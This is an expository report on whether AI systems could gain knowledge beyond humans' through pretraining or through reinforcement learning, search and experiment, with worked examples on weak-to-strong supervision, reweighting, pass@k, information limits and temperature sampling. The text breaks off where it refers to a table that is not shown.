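# Whether superhuman AI knowledge will come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning, search and experiment

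## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), superhuman knowledge means knowledge or skill beyond what people have. Narrow systems have had it for years. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against copies of itself and plays better than any person. The problem is harder for general-purpose systems. Most of what a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) can do comes from text that people wrote, and researchers disagree about how such a model would go beyond its sources. Superhuman knowledge could come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a developer trains the model to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. It could also come from practice with a score, search through many candidate answers, or experiments on the physical world.

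In this report, a system "knows" something if it holds the information in a form that can affect what it does. Researchers use the term *latent knowledge* for what a model represents internally but does not show in its ordinary answers.

### Two models and one supervisor

Two hypothetical models both predict, better than any toxicologist, which new compounds will damage the liver. Developers trained the first only on journals, patents, laboratory records and forum posts. In fitting this text, the model combined scattered findings into a pattern that no toxicologist has noticed. Developers trained the second on very little text, and it relies on regularities that nobody ever wrote down. It learned them over millions of rounds in which it proposed compounds and predicted their effects, an automated laboratory tested the compounds, and the developers scored the predictions against the results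 and adjusted the model.

Suppose a regulator consults each model. She knows less toxicology than either and wants a direct, honest answer about whether a compound is safe to sell. She can train each model on examples she labels herself, but some of her labels will be wrong.

Her labels have a better chance of working with the text-trained model. Human writing often discusses safety in the sense she means, so the model very probably represents that concept already, and her labels only have to identify it. The laboratory-trained model developed its skill by training on a score for test results, and its representations may correspond poorly to "safe to sell". If it lacks the concept, it has to learn it from her labels, which contain her errors.

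In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hope that weak supervisors can supervise stronger models by drawing out what those models already have, without teaching them anything new. They also warn that superhuman abilities may be latent, and harder to draw out, whether the model got them by reinforcement learning or by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict some parts of its data from others. Pretraining is self-supervised learning, so the warning covers it too. For the regulator, the text-trained model's concept of "safe" should be easy to draw out, because its sources use the word constantly, but the unpublished pattern that makes it better than the toxicologists may be hard to draw out.

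The laboratory-trained model may also share some human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from activity inside AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. Chess may be a favourable case, since its rules push any strong player towards some of the same ideas. "Safe to sell" is partly a legal and moral notion, so a model trained only on liver chemistry has less reason to arrive at it.

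### How a language model gets its abilities

Real models mix the two histories. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual order as pretraining on human-generated data, then several stages of fine-tuning, some of them by reinforcement learning, and finally extra computation when somebody uses the model.

In pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The model lowers its penalty by predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true.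 The result of this stage is the *base model*. It continues text fluently, but Burns and colleagues note that the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, for one, does not readily follow instructions.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of data. In its supervised form developers collect prompts x with good responses y and minimise the average of

−log p(y | x),

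which is the pretraining penalty again, applied to the responses. This is imitation, but Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the formula leaves open whom or what the model imitates. People may have written the responses. A developer can equally fill the set with the output of a stronger model, or with answers that a search turned up and an automatic check accepted. The name of a training method therefore settles very little about where a model's knowledge came from.

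*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores instead of demonstrations. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer to a question some probability. The *reward* is a number that a judge or procedure assigns to an answer the model has produced. The *update* is the change to the weights that makes well-rewarded answers more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. Suppose the model produces eight answers to an algebra problem and two are right. Those two get a reward of 1, the other six get 0, and the update shifts probability towards the two. The developer repeats this with thousands of other problems. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the update cannot favour one over another. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) stresses that a model that can carry out every step of a solution separately may still get little or no signal to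 learn from, because it never happens to combine the steps in one attempt.

Developers often also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model they started with. Li and Liu write the objective as

maximise E[R(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the base model's distribution over answers, q is the distribution after training, E[R(y)] is the average reward under q, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best q has a simple form:

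q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a question on which the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. At β = 1 the best policy gives the right answer about 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.2, where moving is cheaper, the figure is about 60%. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever β is. Researchers dispute whether a jump from 1% to 60% adds an ability or only brings out one that the model had, and Qu cites experimental evidence for each view.

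In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a "reward model" to predict those preferences, and the language model trains against the reward model's scores. The reward model has no sound basis for scoring answers that the people could not judge. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, which researchers often call RLVR (for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), the reward comes from a *verifier*, an automatic procedure that scores or accepts a candidate answer. Proof checkers, test suites for computer programs and the rules that decide who has won a game are all verifiers. A verifier can accept an answer that no person could have found or assessed unaided, which makes this kind of training an obvious candidate for getting past human knowledge. But a verifier can also accept bad answers. Qu notes that when a problem has only a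 few possible answers, checking only the final answer will reward guesses.

Verifiers are also useful after training. In *inference-time search*, a system generates many candidate answers to a user's question and keeps or extends those that score best. If the earlier base model, with its 1% chance of a right answer, makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a reliable verifier will pick out a right one. Without a verifier, the user has no way to choose among the 300 answers. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the next time it is asked, its chance of a right answer on each attempt is still 1%.

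Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year the training stages after general pretraining, often built from artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and highly curated data, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power. The origin of new knowledge is therefore a more pressing question than it was when reinforcement learning was a small final step. But computing power is a poor guide to the answer, because a training stage can use a great deal of it and do little more than make existing skills reliable.

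### Three senses of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" to make several claims of very different strength, and arguments about where superhuman knowledge comes from go wrong when they switch between those claims.

The weakest claim is that a system is better than one expert, such as the specialist checking its work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems into levels, defines "Expert" as at least the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill in question and "Exceptional" as at least the 99th. A system at either level may already be superhuman for the regulator's purposes, since she is unlikely to be in the top tenth of toxicologists.

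A system may also be better than the best expert. Morris and colleagues reserve the label "Superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Their examples are all narrow systems: AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for general superintelligence. Roughly, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

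The remaining claim is that a system knows something beyond what any human has written or found. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses H for what humans know and M for what machines know, so M − H is what only machines know. Its best-known example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong and novel move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

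A system can outperform every human without knowing anything new. Schut and colleagues list three ways in which superhuman ability may arise: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans lack. A chess engine that relied on computing power alone could beat everybody while using only human ideas about what makes a position good. A system can also find something new without being rated superhuman. Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo, which played move 37, at "Exceptional", one level below "Superhuman".

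From here on, "superhuman knowledge" mostly means knowledge beyond what any human has written or found. Of the three claims, only this one makes the question of origin hard. A model could outdo a single expert, for example, just by having read more.

Under this definition, knowledge is superhuman only relative to a date, because people catch up. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to be absent from human games and taught them to four leading grandmasters, whose choice of moves then came closer to AlphaZero's. Whatever the grandmasters learned is now human knowledge. The definition also covers a conclusion that follows from two published papers but that nobody has reached, because nobody has read the papers together. Schut and colleagues likewise count new reasoning over existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. Including such conclusions matters a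 good deal for pretraining, because its most plausible contribution is of this kind.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a broadly superhuman model, because no such model exists. Burns and colleagues devised a substitute test in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Many later researchers have used the same design, which has three parts for each task.

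- **Weak supervisor.** The experimenters fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. They then run it on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions, mistakes included, as "weak labels".
- **Strong student.** They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone.
- **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision.

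The experimenters score all three against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. The tasks were language classification on 22 datasets, finding the best next move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. When the student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from, they call the result *weak-to-strong generalization*.

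Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores below its supervisor has a negative PGR.

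Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in student accuracy move it a lot when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. The ceiling also requires correct labels, so experimenters can compute PGR only for tasks whose answers somebody already has. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such labels will be missing for the tasks that eventually matter, which a superhuman model solves and humans cannot evaluate.

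The *elicitation* reading of a positive PGR is that the student learned to represent the task well during pretraining, and the weak labels only show it which of its abilities to use. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a version of this for small two-layer networks, in which the strong model learns the supervisor's task by drawing on its pretrained knowledge.

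## What makes knowledge new to a model

The elicitation reading assumes that we can distinguish abilities the student already had from those the labels gave it. This is hard with language models, because a model that fails a question a hundred times may get it right on the next attempt. Whether training then taught the answer or only made it more frequent depends on where we set the limit of what the model could already do. Answers also differ in the evidence they need. A model can derive a theorem from axioms, but somebody has to test an untried compound to learn whether it harms the liver.

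### Elicitation, creation and reach

Li and Liu judge what is new to a model by what it can produce in practice. Its *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and further training. *Elicitation* is training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable. *Creation* is training that changes the set, so that the model can produce something it couldn't within those budgets before.

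Every behaviour would pass a simpler test that asked only whether the base model gives it any probability at all. The last step of a language model turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero, so every token is possible at every point. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text is therefore possible too. An untrained network that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 200-token proof with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. A billion computers, each making a billion attempts a second for a billion years, would make only about 3 × 10³⁴ attempts. By the simpler test, the proof is still among the network's abilities, and no training could ever create a new ability.

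Sampling settings also matter, because many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which reduces the probability of some answers to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues therefore define access for a model together with its sampling settings. They call a question accessible if the chance of a verified answer exceeds some threshold ε.

Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regimes by how easily the base model reaches them.

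The base model already produces some behaviour often under ordinary sampling, so training only has to make it reliable. Li and Liu put much instruction following, formatting and style in this category, and they expect demonstrations and rewards to have similar effects on it.

Other behaviour is rare but reachable, meaning that it seldom appears in a single attempt but does appear across many. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake making such behaviour more frequent for creating it, because benchmark scores can rise so much. Reinforcement learning may also look better than it is if researchers compare it with fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, which may contain none of the rare successes. A fairer comparison is with fine-tuning on the model's own answers that a verifier has marked correct.

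Behaviour behind a barrier takes a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in ten trillion tries. If something could confirm each step as it came, the model would need only about 20 tries per step, or 200 in total. Li and Liu count crossing such a barrier as creation and credit it to whatever changed how the system generates its attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. But the arithmetic suggests that if nothing can recognise partial progress, a barrier is just a very small probability, and this regime differs from the rare-but-reachable one only in degree.

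Finally, some behaviour is out of reach because the model has no examples to imitate and no successful attempts to reward. Li and Liu describe this as the limit in which the base probability is zero. They add that "out of reach" holds only for the current model, budget and training process. More pretraining, new data or a different architecture can change it.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

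The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which the regimes lean on, has a short derivation. Write the objective as a sum over all possible answers,

Σ q(y)R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p₀(y)),

and require the probabilities q(y) to add up to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the requirement. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

R(y) − β[log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] − λ = 0.

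Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β).

The last factor is the same for every answer and only makes the total come to 1, so

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The best policy is the base model's own distribution with each answer's probability scaled up according to its reward. An answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of exp(1/β) over an answer with a reward of 0, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A right answer that starts with a probability of 0.001 then has a weight of about 22, against 0.999 for everything else, and ends at about 0.96. A right answer that starts at 10⁻⁹ only reaches about 0.00002. Wu and colleagues add that, with rewards of 0 and 1, every correct answer grows by the same factor. An ingenious proof that starts out a thousand times rarer than a clumsy one therefore stays a thousand times rarer.

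To find out how reachable an answer was to begin with, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For the answer that starts at 0.001, pass@64 is about 6% and pass@1024 about 64%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| Base model's chance per attempt | After reweighting, β = 0.1 | Base model's pass@64 | Base model's pass@1024 |
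|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.000001 | 2.2% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.000000001 | 0.002% | 0.000006% | 0.0001% |

The one-in-a-million answer is a hard case for Li and Liu's distinction between creation and elicitation. It was very unlikely to appear in 1,024 samples, but after reweighting raises its probability to 2.2%, it is almost certain to appear in the same number. This counts as creation by their definition, because the accessible support has grown, yet it happened through reweighting, which they associate with elicitation. They limit their claim to updates that stay close to the base model, which partly addresses the problem. Wu and colleagues accept that reweighting can widen practical access to answers in the tail of the distribution. On either account, a claim that training created an ability means little without a stated sampling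 budget.

The formula also overstates what real training can do. It gives the best policy when the reward of every possible answer is known, whereas a training run has rewards only for answers the model actually produced. Lowering β to about 0.048 raises even the one-in-a-billion answer to 50% in the formula, but a run of a million attempts has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing that answer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this in an artificial world, where the outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. Below about 35 such groups, reinforcement learning sharpened what the model already did, and above that it discovered the action. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck. The figure of 35 is specific to that world and its training recipes, and the paper does not present it as a general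 constant. *MInTRL* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that the probability at which an answer appears in testing need not be the probability at which training can learn from it.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, though, because it treats each question separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a success under any one of the world's rules strengthened a mechanism that the model used for all of them. Practice on questions a model sometimes gets right may therefore help it answer others that it never got right. Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning is about how often this happens, and the main evidence is pass@k measurements on real models.

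Those measurements have two weaknesses. First, finding no success is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no success, one can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.00037. If an answer has a probability of 0.0001, 8,192 samples would miss it 44% of the time, yet the reweighting formula at β = 0.1 would raise its probability to 69%. An ability that looks new may therefore have been in the tail of the model's distribution all along. Second, a model can succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, even a random guesser has a pass@64 of practically 100%. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes.

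### What follows from the given, and what needs a measurement

An answer that is new to a model may follow from information it already has, or it may depend on new observations. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, and a theorem follows from its axioms, so somebody with unlimited time could find either without looking at anything else. Whether an untried compound harms the liver depends on facts that nobody has yet recorded. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They say a system can keep improving through more computation, which reveals consequences already implicit in its data, or through observations and experiments, which add to the data.

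A theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, makes the limit on computation exact. Let I(X;Y) be the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which learning one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other. Let X be the fact in question, D everything the learner has observed, and Z whatever it computes from D, with random numbers if it likes. Then

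I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a proof in two lines. One can split the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z).

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information Z adds about X when D is already known. It is zero because Z comes from D and random numbers independent of X. The term I(X;D|Z) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

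For the liver, suppose that half of all compounds of some type are harmful, so that each new one carries one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that a perfect reader of the entire literature could classify each of them with 80% confidence. The literature then holds about 0.28 bits about each compound. No model that has only the literature can do better on average, however large it is and however long it reasons. A reliable test of the compound supplies the missing 0.72 bits. In general, if the learner also receives a signal S from outside, the ceiling rises to

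I(X;D) + I(X;S|D),

and the second term is what the signal contributes beyond the data.

Li, Sun and Deng conclude that a model that trains only on its own output, with no outside signal, can at best keep the information it has and will usually lose some. They describe a judge model that had to infer its own grading criteria and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers it graded stayed the same, but it accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

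The inequality allows a model to improve by training on its own output, because a model can get better at using information without gaining any. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on text the models had generated from only a start-of-text marker, with no prompts, teacher, verifier or reward, and found that this can improve a model. A model's own text worked better than text from stronger models with a different training history. They attribute this to the procedure amplifying what the model already knows, which would make it a clear case of elicitation.

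The ceiling is so high that it hardly matters for knowledge that follows from what the learner is given. By this measure, a learner that has the rules of chess has complete information about the best move in every position, yet a beginner who has just read the rules still loses. Philosophers met the same difficulty in logic. On the traditional view, the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information beyond the premises, so every theorem would be uninformative to anyone who accepts the axioms. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) reports that he thought any clever freshman would ask what logic and mathematics were for if deduction told us nothing new. Carl Hempel had answered that a theorem can be new only psychologically, because we had not noticed what we were committed to.

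Finding a conclusion takes real work, so its novelty is more than the lapse of attention that Hempel's answer makes it seem. Hintikka separated *depth information*, which deduction never increases and which no procedure can always compute, from *surface information*, which is computable and which deduction can increase. His scheme still treated all of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") as uninformative, although researchers believe that no efficient procedure can decide all of its inferences. D'Agostino and Floridi attribute this difficulty to what they call virtual information, assumptions that the premises do not contain and that a reasoner has to adopt temporarily. For example, to see that C follows from "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C", one supposes A, then supposes B, though the premises assert neither. They grade inferences by how deeply such suppositions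 nest, and the computation required rises with the depth. The later *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats deduction as informative but not empirical.

Computer scientists have a measure that fits this view. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of predictors that an observer can afford to run. The usable information in X about Y is

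I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase it. Their example is a message encrypted with a known public key. To an unlimited computer the encrypted text and the plain text are equivalent. To an ordinary reader the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decryption creates some. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, denies that there is any violation, since the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about words,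 because the inequality holds for mutual information and fails for usable information.

Zenil and colleagues use a toy search to measure the gap between the information data contain and the information a learner can extract. One of n positions holds a mark, and the learner may inspect b of them. With n = 1,024, the full data determine the position, which is worth 10 bits. A learner that can inspect only half of the positions gets 5.5 bits on average. Inspecting more positions would give it more information from the same data. Systems that learn games by playing against themselves benefit from the same effect on a much larger scale.

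The distinction also affects whether a verifier counts as a source of new information. Li, Sun and Deng list proof checkers among the outside signals that bring new information into training. But if a learner has the exact axioms and rules of proof, a checker adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the rules already determine every verdict. It adds fast, error-free computation. A language model may have learned the rules imperfectly, in which case the checker also corrects its mistakes about them. A laboratory test does add information, because what the learner already has does not determine the result.

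Whether a compound's properties can be derived depends on what one takes as given. Some properties of small molecules can be derived from quantum mechanics, and an experiment there saves an enormous calculation. Whether a compound harms the liver also depends on how human livers happen to work, which people know only from observation.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two published lemmas together prove a theorem, but nobody has combined them. The theorem would be new to humanity. Whether it is new to a model depends on more than whether the model has both lemmas. Qu built a small version of this case from two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits by one place and one that adds three to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but were never shown the two combined. None of them produced a correct answer to any of 150 problems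 that needed both, even with 64 attempts at each.

Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero, but the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, went on to solve 48% of the test problems on the first attempt. Before the training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries, so it had a few successes to learn from. The other two needed help first. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6% on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. The strings are far simpler than mathematics, but the experiment shows that a model can have the parts of a skill without being able to combine them. At a budget of 64 attempts per problem, Gemma's gain counts as creation, although it had both parts from the start.

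Some facts are implied by data nobody has analysed. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain pair of drugs develop kidney trouble unusually often, and a learner with the records could derive that pattern. If the records were in the pretraining data, the model's weights probably hold only a compressed trace of them, and by the data processing inequality the weights cannot hold more information about the pattern than the records did. The pattern may then be derivable from the corpus but not from the model, unless the model reads the records again. Even with the records, a learner might not be able to tell whether the drugs *cause* the trouble. Zenil and colleagues stress that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, so causal conclusions need additional assumptions or an intervention. For example, doctors might prescribe the pair mostly to patients whose kidneys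 are already failing, and it may take a trial to rule that out.

The last case is a correct 200-token proof that appears once in a million samples. A network that picks tokens at random would produce it with probability 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, so the base model must already supply nearly all of what is needed to find the proof. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) defines a problem as within the base model's support if the chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the answer's length. For random tokens, the chance shrinks exponentially. One in a million is higher than 1/200³, or one in eight million, but the definition concerns how the chance shrinks as answers get longer, so a single probability cannot show whether a problem meets it.

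A single success also leaves the true rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000. A developer who makes 64 attempts at each problem would almost certainly miss the proof. Someone who wants this one theorem badly enough to keep trying, at a cent per attempt, would pay about $10,000 for it, provided that a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt.

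## Whether a model trained on human text can exceed its authors

A correct proof that appears once in a million samples is useful only if something can pick it out. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack exactly this. Sutton, in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, retells an old joke about a referee who calls a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He applies it to all systems that learn to resemble a set of examples. His argument has four premises:

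1. Such a system produces output like its examples, so whatever is good in the output comes from the people or the world that supplied them.
2. Whatever departs from the examples comes from the random choices the system makes as it generates.
3. The system cannot evaluate what it generates, so it cannot tell a good departure from a bad one.
4. Discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping those.

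Sutton concludes that a model trained on human text can be novel or good but never both at once, and that it cannot discover anything on its own.

Sutton limits his argument to pretraining and imitation by themselves. He credits AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with finding things that are both novel and good, because each does more than learn from examples. He also accepts that a person who generates many pictures and keeps the best has made a discovery together with the model. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* adds that language models combined with search, verifiers or reinforcement learning can also take part in discovery, though it is unclear how far this extends beyond games, programming and other easily tested work. The Tech (2026), MIT's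 student newspaper, reports his view that large-scale pretraining is a "dead end" for superintelligence.

David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models are close to exhausting what they can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They claim that models have used most of the high-quality sources or soon will. They add that existing data cannot capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, which lie beyond current human understanding. They think rewards from human judges impose a similar limit, because judges may not recognize a better strategy.

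A model also learns its authors' mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained to reason from the human thought of its time, which might have explained a physical problem through animism 5,000 years ago, in theistic terms 1,000 years ago and by Newtonian mechanics 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver has made the same point with a model trained among people who believe the earth is flat, which would go on repeating that belief unless it could test it.

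Silver and Sutton's claim is more cautious than the phrase "dead end" suggests. They write that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree with him and still expect language models to go a long way (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*).

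### Learning from examples without copying them

One of Sutton's own examples, AlphaFold, counts against the premise that departures from the data are random. Its developers trained it mainly by supervised learning, on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. It then used regularities in those examples to predict structures that nobody had worked out, many of them accurately.

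Sutton could answer that AlphaFold's training examples are measurements of nature, while a language model's are things people said. That seems right, but then the limit would come from what the examples record rather than from supervised learning itself.

### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

Predicting a text can also be much harder than writing it, which the premise that output can only be as good as its sources overlooks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are predictors, not imitators*. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which a computer can do almost instantly. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and can predict the primes only by factoring it. For products of 600 digits, no known method can do that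 on existing computers. Scientific papers pose a milder version of the problem. Researchers copy the numbers in a results section from their instruments, but the model has to predict them from the description of the experiment.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the pretraining penalty would keep falling as a model improved well past the level of the people who wrote the text, but not that models improve that far. Nobody expects next-token prediction to teach a network to factor 600-digit numbers, and a model can reach a low average penalty without learning to do so because pages that require it are rare.

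The argument does complicate Silver's example. Suppose the flat-earth society has sailors whose logbooks record the height of the pole star each night. The star sinks by about one degree for every 111 kilometres they sail south, as it would on a sphere. A model that doesn't know this and spreads its guesses evenly over ten plausible values gets a penalty of 2.3 for each entry, while a model that has learned the rule gets almost none. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the geometry of a sphere when it predicts logbooks, and towards the answer "flat" when it predicts what people say about the earth. Such a model could have latent knowledge that the earth is round and still answer "flat" when asked. It could also learn only a table of star heights for familiar ports, which would predict the usual voyages equally well.

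Language models can predict some experimental results better than specialists. In a 2024 paper, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, which suggests that the ability came from pretraining. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none, but the training data may have included some of the results in another form. Choosing between two findings is also much easier than proposing one.

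Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the idea further in a 2023 interview. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, so one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of extraordinary insight would do, even if no such person exists. But no such person has written anything for the model to learn from. Pretraining therefore cannot correct the model's picture of someone wiser than every author, and much human writing about imaginary geniuses is fiction.

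In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says that language models learn from what a person did in a given situation, and denies that imitating people requires a model of the world. He is right that predicting what people will say is different from predicting what will happen. But in a logbook or a results section, what the author writes next depends on what happened, so a model cannot predict the text well without predicting the event. Probably only a small share of human writing is like this, and Sutton's objection is stronger for the rest.

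### What averaging many authors can do

Sutton's premise that a generative model cannot evaluate its output is not quite true either. The model gives every possible answer a probability, which roughly reflects how many of its authors would have given that answer. Users can make it favour the likelier answers by lowering the sampling *temperature*, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

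p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the model gives its most probable answer every time.

Suppose chess experts pick the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly is also right 40% of the time at a sampling temperature of τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the right move gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each wrong move 0.2² = 0.04, so the model is right 0.16/0.28 = 57% of the time. At τ = 0.25, it is right 84% of the time.

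A group of specialists could produce exactly these numbers. For example, five experts might each know one field perfectly and guess among four options in the other four fields. On each question, one expert knows the answer and the other four guess, so the right answer gets (1 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 40% of the responses and each wrong one gets 20%. Each expert also scores 40% on a test covering all five fields equally. A model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%.

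Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove general results of this kind. They use "transcendence" for the case in which a model does better than the best expert in its data. Without a lower temperature, transcendence is impossible in their setting. If k experts are equally likely to answer each question and expert i earns an average reward of Rᵢ, a perfect imitator earns

(1/k) Σ Rᵢ ≤ max Rᵢ.

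At low enough temperatures, the model beats the best expert if and only if the most common answer does. Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently, applying the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, but their version also converges to the most common answer as τ approaches 0.

Averaging fails when the experts make the same mistake. Suppose some positions contain a trap, so that 50% of players choose the same wrong move, 30% choose the right one and 10% choose each of the other two. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse, as the middle column shows. The last column shows a test in which 30% of positions contain the trap.

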